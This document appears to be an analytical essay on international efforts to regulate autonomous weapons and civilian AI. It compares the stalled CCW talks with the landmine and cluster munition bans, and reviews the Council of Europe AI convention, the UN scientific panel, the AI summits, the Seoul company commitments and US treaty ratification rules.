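The conference adopted the last version shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. The group has until 2028 to write a text, and the parties will not decide until then whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC said it regretted it.

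The reversion point helps to explain why a large majority conceded so much. Without a new mandate, the expert group would have had no further work, which would have suited Russia better than the treaty's supporters. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government was one of seven leading the push for a treaty, said, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026)). Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Whether or not this was true, the claim was useful to Russia because it left other delegations to make the concessions.

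It is harder to tell what the United States would have done alone. It prefers voluntary rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that its delegates, unlike Russia's, were looking for a text that everyone could accept (Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026)). The United States may have been more willing to be constructive if it expected another government to object. The same summary lists Japan, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among those that resisted a binding law, although France and Germany were among the 50 states that asked for a negotiating mandate in October. The two may have changed their minds, or wanted negotiations without wanting to be bound by the result.

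### Two bans made elsewhere

Campaigners respond to the consensus rule with venue shifting, which means moving negotiations to another forum. They did this successfully with landmines and with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In both cases a CCW review conference failed to agree on a ban, and a medium-sized country then invited willing governments to negotiate one outside the UN.

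A review conference that began in 1995 produced only an amended protocol on mines, with complicated restrictions. In October 1996 Canada hosted 75 states that wanted a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them at the close of the meeting by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Norway announced its own process on cluster munitions in 2006, on the last day of the review conference that had refused to negotiate on them.

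| | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading states** | Canada, with a core group including Austria, Norway and South Africa | Norway, with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru |
| **Length of the process** | 14 months | 15 months |
| **Who could negotiate the final text** | States that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban | States that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban |
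| **Voting rule on substance** | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| **Parties in 2022** | 164 | 110 |
| **Major powers outside** | China, India, Russia, United States | China, India, Russia, United States |

According to Human Rights Watch, neither conference needed to vote on substance. The possibility of a vote was enough to prevent a veto, since a state that disliked a clause could bargain over it or leave, but could not stop the others. The entry condition probably mattered as much as the voting rule. The organisers gave a vote only to governments that had endorsed the aim, which excluded those most likely to oppose it. States that had not endorsed the declaration could observe the final talks on mines.

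The United States took part in the final talks on mines. It asked for changes, including a geographic exception that would let it keep its mines in Korea. The conference refused, and the United States did not sign. Some substantial military powers joined both treaties, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the process that banned them.

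### The General Assembly and the campaign

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have so far tried the UN General Assembly, where every member has one vote and no state has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding, but they can start treaty negotiations, as one did in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Austria has led a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons. The table gives the votes on them in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all UN members.

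| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Created consultations in New York |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Urged states to finish the expert group's elements with a view to negotiations |

Russia voted against all three. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, after Trump had returned to office.

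The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. At least 96 states took part, and governments without a seat in the Geneva group had a chance to speak (Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025)). Many of them called for a treaty, but the meeting had no power to begin writing one.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that lobbies governments and tracks their positions, listed 130 countries in August 2026 as favouring a binding instrument in principle. Only a little over 70 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. A country that wanted to host an independent process would have to start with this smaller group.

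The ICRC, which has a recognised role in developing the laws of war, wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. In August 2026, they still said that the CCW conference "offers the clearest path available" (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The head of the Norwegian Red Cross was less hopeful and, two days before the conference opened, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the earlier bans.

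Stop Killer Robots also points to a way around the veto inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol even if other states object. Russia could still claim a veto over the resulting protocol, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt it "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus.

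The new mandate makes it harder for governments to negotiate outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch found in 2022 that some were already afraid of seeming to undermine the CCW by doing so. They can now argue that the expert group should have its two years. Norway could point to an outright refusal in 2006, but a government that wants to act now has to explain why it will not wait until 2028.

### Do such treaties change anything?

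Supporters of a treaty that the main military powers do not join argue that it makes a weapon shameful to use and hard to sell, even for countries outside the treaty. Sceptics reply that it binds only countries that would have shown restraint anyway, and may leave them weaker than neighbours that did not join.

The two earlier bans had large effects on their members. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines and cleared hundreds of square kilometres of land. According to Human Rights Watch, as of 2022 no party to the cluster munitions treaty had been reported using the weapons since the treaty was adopted, and the parties had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles. These facts do not settle the argument, because the governments that joined may have been those that had the least use for the weapons.

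Evidence from countries outside the treaties is more informative. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate in which foreign sales rarely won approval. By then, many banks and pension funds had stopped investing in producers. The United States also stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the mine treaty, so the campaign against mines may have mattered more than the treaty.

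The war in Ukraine showed the limits of the stigma against cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines. Russia has used both weapons there on a large scale. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from 2023 and antipersonnel mines from 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the mine treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every means of defence. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but other parties dispute whether this is legal.

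The withdrawals support the sceptics on one point, that a ban is fragile when a threatening neighbour has not accepted it. But they also count against the claim that such treaties bind only countries that would have acted the same way without them, since those countries would have had no reason to withdraw. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and it had to leave the treaty before it could lawfully acquire new ones.

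Russia seems to expect a treaty to matter, since it spent a week in Geneva resisting the start of negotiations on a protocol it could have declined to join. It may also have seen the dispute as a way to punish the EU.

Autonomous weapons will be harder to stigmatise than mines. A mine is easy to recognise, and so are the injuries it causes. A drone that needs human permission to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update can remove the requirement. If the armies that stay outside a treaty expect autonomy to decide future wars, they also have more to lose by giving it up than they had by giving up mines. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 is a discouraging precedent. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it, and they have continued to modernise their arsenals.

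### Civilian AI models

The CCW covers weapons, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would not require compute reporting or the testing of civilian models. Supporters of such duties could still negotiate a treaty among willing states, as supporters of the mine ban did, but they would face a more concentrated industry. Dozens of countries had made or stockpiled mines, and many of them joined the ban. The main developers of frontier models are in the United States and China, so if neither country joined, the treaty would cover only a small part of the training it was meant to regulate.

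An AI treaty that only some countries join would also protect its members less than the landmine treaty does. A country that clears its minefields has fewer casualties even if Russia never joins. If the danger is that an AI model escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon, a single developer outside the treaty could cause harm in every country inside it. The stigma may be weaker too, because hundreds of millions of people use AI models and benefit from them, while few people outside armies wanted landmines.

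The argument about markets applies better to AI. AI companies sell directly to customers in countries that do not develop frontier models. Members of a treaty could refuse to admit a model unless its developer had reported the training run and let others test the result, much as the EU now imposes obligations on models sold in its market. The members' markets would have to be large enough that leaving them would hurt developers, since companies have already held products back from Europe. Some potential members also control supplies that developers need. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But market access gives members little influence over a model that a company trains and uses only in its home country.

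Because development is so concentrated, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover most frontier training without any vote at the UN. Only those two governments could veto it at the international level, though a formal American treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States said that Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed human control of autonomous weapons during the week of the Geneva conference, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

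## The Council of Europe AI convention, the UN scientific panel and the AI summits

A powerful state can hold back an international agreement in three ways. It can stop the others from adopting a text, as any party can in the talks on autonomous weapons. It can make them weaken the text by refusing to join otherwise. Or it can stay outside, so that the agreement does not cover its companies.

Since 2022, governments have tried three other routes to common rules on civilian AI. No single state could block adoption in any of them, so the disputes were about whether to weaken the texts and whether to join.

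| Route | What adoption requires | What happens if a major power refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention** | Two thirds of the votes cast by member governments, including a majority of all members | The convention goes ahead but does not bind that state |
| **UN General Assembly decisions** | A majority of votes cast, or two thirds on important questions, if any state asks for a vote | The new body exists but may get no help from that state |
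| **AI summits** | Nothing formal, because each government decides whether to sign | The declaration appears without that state's name |

### How the convention came to treat companies differently

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Committee on AI began work on a treaty in 2022. The EU took part, along with 11 non-member states including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, but China did not.

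The United States had no vote in the Council of Europe. But *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, points out that the treaty's reach depended on the signatures of countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a convention without the United States would have left them subject only to the laws of the countries where they do business.

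The committee's chair proposed a strict text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), in June 2022. It applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". It banned some uses, such as social scoring that decides who gets essential services, and gave people a right to human review of important decisions. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which published the draft, wrongly describes it as limited to the public sector.

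At the request of the United States, government delegates began drafting the convention in closed meetings in early 2023, without campaigners or companies. According to a press report cited by Statewatch, the committee never formally decided to do this, but the secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as a decision.

The United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Israel, also wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). In mid-2023 the United States proposed an opt-in, under which the treaty would apply to companies only in countries that chose to extend it to them. The EU preferred an opt-out. Both could have led to the same result, but under an opt-out the American government would have had to announce that it was exempting its companies, while under an opt-in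 it could leave them out without announcing anything.

| Text | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| **June 2022** | Covered on the same terms as public bodies |
| **July 2023** | No longer covered directly |
| **December 2023** | Three options: equal coverage; "appropriate steps" by each state; or equal coverage in principle, with states dealing with companies "progressively" |
| **Final, 2024** | Each state must address the risks from companies, but chooses how |

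The question was still open in the December text, published by the Council of Europe (2023) three months before the deadline. The talks stalled in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The European Commission and the American delegation then settled the scope largely between themselves, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. The committee finished in March, ministers adopted the convention in May, and the United States signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, the day it opened.

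Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each state to declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The United States therefore did not get a complete exemption. But the official explanatory report, quoted in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), accepts "administrative and voluntary measures". An American government could probably cite something like the White House Accord as such a measure.

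Stoyanova warns that the influence of individual states is hard to document because the organisation keeps their positions secret, as it has for its treaties since the 1960s. Some of the vagueness also predates the American campaign, since a 2020 study for the Council of Europe had already suggested a framework convention, which sets broad principles, partly because more states would be willing to join one. The evidence of American influence is stronger on the treatment of private companies. Euractiv saw the text of the American proposal, and the committee dropped direct coverage of companies about a month after Euractiv's report appeared.

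### What campaigners and companies did

Campaigners could comment on drafts and attend plenary sessions. In an open letter, ARTICLE 19 and dozens of other organisations asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. Neither request succeeded. The convention excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

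The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, agreed with the campaigners about companies, unanimously calling the treaty's separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole". It urged member states to close the loophole when they ratified, but its opinion did not bind the ministers. Merve Hickok, who leads the campaign group CAIDP, had objected to the secrecy and the security exemption, but still called the treaty "a historic moment" in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Adopts First International Treaty on AI Governance*.

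Some companies commented on the first draft, but they also lost access to the drafting meetings. The published documents do not show whether any of them asked for the American position. They needed access less than the campaigners did, because a government with great leverage was already arguing for a result that suited them.

The convention would do little for compute reporting or evaluation mandates even if every signatory ratified it. It does not mention training compute. It obliges states to require testing before a system's first use only "where appropriate", and it exempts research and development unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

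### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by its duties. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had already given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

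The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Fifteen other signatories are member states. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could therefore bring the convention into force with one more signatory, and no large country could prevent it. If all four ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

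While it remains outside the convention, the United States can only withhold its ratification. If it joined, it could block amendments once the convention is in force, because every party must accept them before they take effect. It could also stop the Council of Europe from inviting a country that did not help negotiate the text, such as China, because all the parties must agree to the invitation.

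The Europeans accepted the weaker text in the hope that the United States would join. In an invented example, a treaty's effect equals its strictness, on the earlier 0-to-10 scale, multiplied by the share of frontier development in the countries that join.

| Treaty | Strictness | Share covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, without the United States | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Weak, with the United States | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
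| Weak, and the United States signs but never ratifies | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |

Softening the convention to meet American concerns is worthwhile if it brings the United States in, but the other negotiators have to make that concession before they know whether it will. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, identified this risk before the convention opened for signature, noting that negotiators had already softened the text even though it was hard to imagine the Senate approving a new human rights treaty.

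The actual loss is smaller than in the example, because the convention sets only a minimum. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. The American campaign therefore left other governments free to regulate companies, but removed their common obligation to do so on the same terms as for public bodies.

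### The UN panel and the vote Washington lost

In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance*, Javadi doubted that the UN would produce a binding treaty, given the convention's compromises. So far the General Assembly has taken more modest steps. In September 2024 it promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments in the Global Digital Compact, and in August 2025 it settled how both would work.

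| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Refuse to consider a late Russian amendment to the Pact for the Future, which included the Compact | 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions |
| September 2024 | Adopt the Pact and the Compact | No vote |
| August 2025 | Create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appoint the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |

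The Assembly usually seeks consensus, but any member can ask for a vote and may lose it. Russia's objection in 2024 delayed the Pact by less than a day. In the Geneva talks on weapons, a similar objection could have blocked agreement.

The United States could not block the appointment of the UN scientific panel on AI in 2026. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. When the Secretary-General proposed the panel's members, American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and voted no. Only Paraguay joined them, while China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. The panel includes two American academics, because its members serve as individuals and do not need their governments' approval.

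China had good reason to support both bodies. Each UN member has one vote, many developing countries want help with AI more than they want rules for it, and the resolution covers only non-military uses. In July 2025 China also proposed an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. China and the United States were closer in 2024, when each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI that the other supported. The American resolution was on safe and trustworthy AI systems, and the Chinese one was on helping poorer countries to use AI.

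The 2025 resolution limited what the two bodies could deliver in 2026. Under it, the panel produces one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the report can describe a danger but not recommend a law. The first Dialogue, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026, was to produce a co-chairs' summary instead of a negotiated agreement. The resolution also allows no more than two panel members to share a nationality or an employer.

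The panel also has no right to information such as a developer's test results or the amount of computation used in a training run. A government that stays outside the panel can therefore still limit what it learns, by withholding its own evaluations and giving its companies no reason to be more open. But a company may cooperate with the panel regardless of its government's position.

The resolution lets companies, academics and campaigners take part in the Dialogue, but only governments vote in the Assembly. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and employees of leading AI companies, used the opening of the Assembly's session to call for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. To get even an Assembly resolution on the subject, they would need a member state to propose it.

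### Four summits

The British government invited ministers and company leaders to Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the risks of frontier models. Three more summits followed. The summits' declarations are not binding, so a refusal to sign matters mainly as a signal.

| Summit | Governments that signed | Notable absences | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley**, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None | Some would let governments test new models |
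| **Seoul**, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | 16 would publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk |
| **Paris**, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | Frameworks from Seoul due |
| **New Delhi**, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None among the main AI powers | Some would share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

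The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. China signed it but did not join the plan for testing models, and later attended the Seoul summit without joining the ministers' statement.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and his government disliked the text's emphasis on inclusion and international governance. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The number of missing signatures therefore would not show how to change the text.

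A year later all the main powers signed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and described its initiatives as voluntary. The Trump administration still opposed global governance, which Kratsios rejected again at the summit, but it could sign because the hosts had written a text that required little. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled while attention to catastrophic risk declined, so that number is a poor measure of what a declaration achieves.

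Civil society had a marginal role in the first summit, at Bletchley. Before it met, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the British government had favoured large technology companies over the communities and workers AI would affect. The Paris and New Delhi summits were much larger and more open, but their broader agendas left less time for the frontier risks that some safety groups cared about most. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity.

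The Bletchley summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 edition, but the scientists published it anyway.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

The companies at Seoul promised more than the governments did. Each promised to state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The list of signatories later grew to 20, including Chinese firms such as Zhipu AI.

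METR counted 12 of the 20 companies as having published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline. No government could penalise the other eight. In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing adequate safety information. Google denied the accusation.

Some companies have since loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training when its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. These promises are weak because each company can revise its own, and has a reason to do so if it expects its rivals to keep developing models.

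The commitments had a more lasting effect through legislation, which didn't require any country to agree to a treaty. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois made such frameworks compulsory, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for a similar document. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, but the commitments made the practice common enough for legislators to present their bills as writing down what responsible companies already did.

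### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier AI developers, have also held direct talks. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal discussion of AI risks and announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either military to give up a system it was known to have, and it has no means of verification.

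Either government can end a bilateral understanding, and the two will reach one most easily where they already want the same thing. An agreement to report training runs would be harder to reach, because each government would have to reveal something about its progress and trust the other's figures.

### The Senate's two-thirds rule

To ratify a binding treaty on AI, the US president would normally need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could block it if all 100 voted. In a Senate with 56 Democrats, 11 Republicans would have to join them, the same number as for overriding a veto. Unlike a veto override, a treaty also needs the president's support. He decides whether to send it to the Senate, and he can decline to ratify it even after senators approve.

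A treaty that would require little change to American law can still fail in the Senate. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed, although supporters had stressed that American law already met the convention's standards. Opponents feared that it would give foreigners influence over American families and schools, and concessions on the wording were unlikely to reassure them. The Senate did approve the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime in 2006, without a recorded vote. That treaty helped American police get evidence from abroad, so senators could see what their country would gain.

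US presidents can sometimes join an international agreement without the Senate's approval. Barack Obama did this in 2013 with a UN convention on mercury pollution, which the United States could carry out under existing law. A president who liked the Council of Europe's AI convention might try the same, because it requires so little new law. But if a treaty obliged companies to report large training runs or submit to outside tests, the president would need Congress to pass a statute imposing those duties, unless one already existed.
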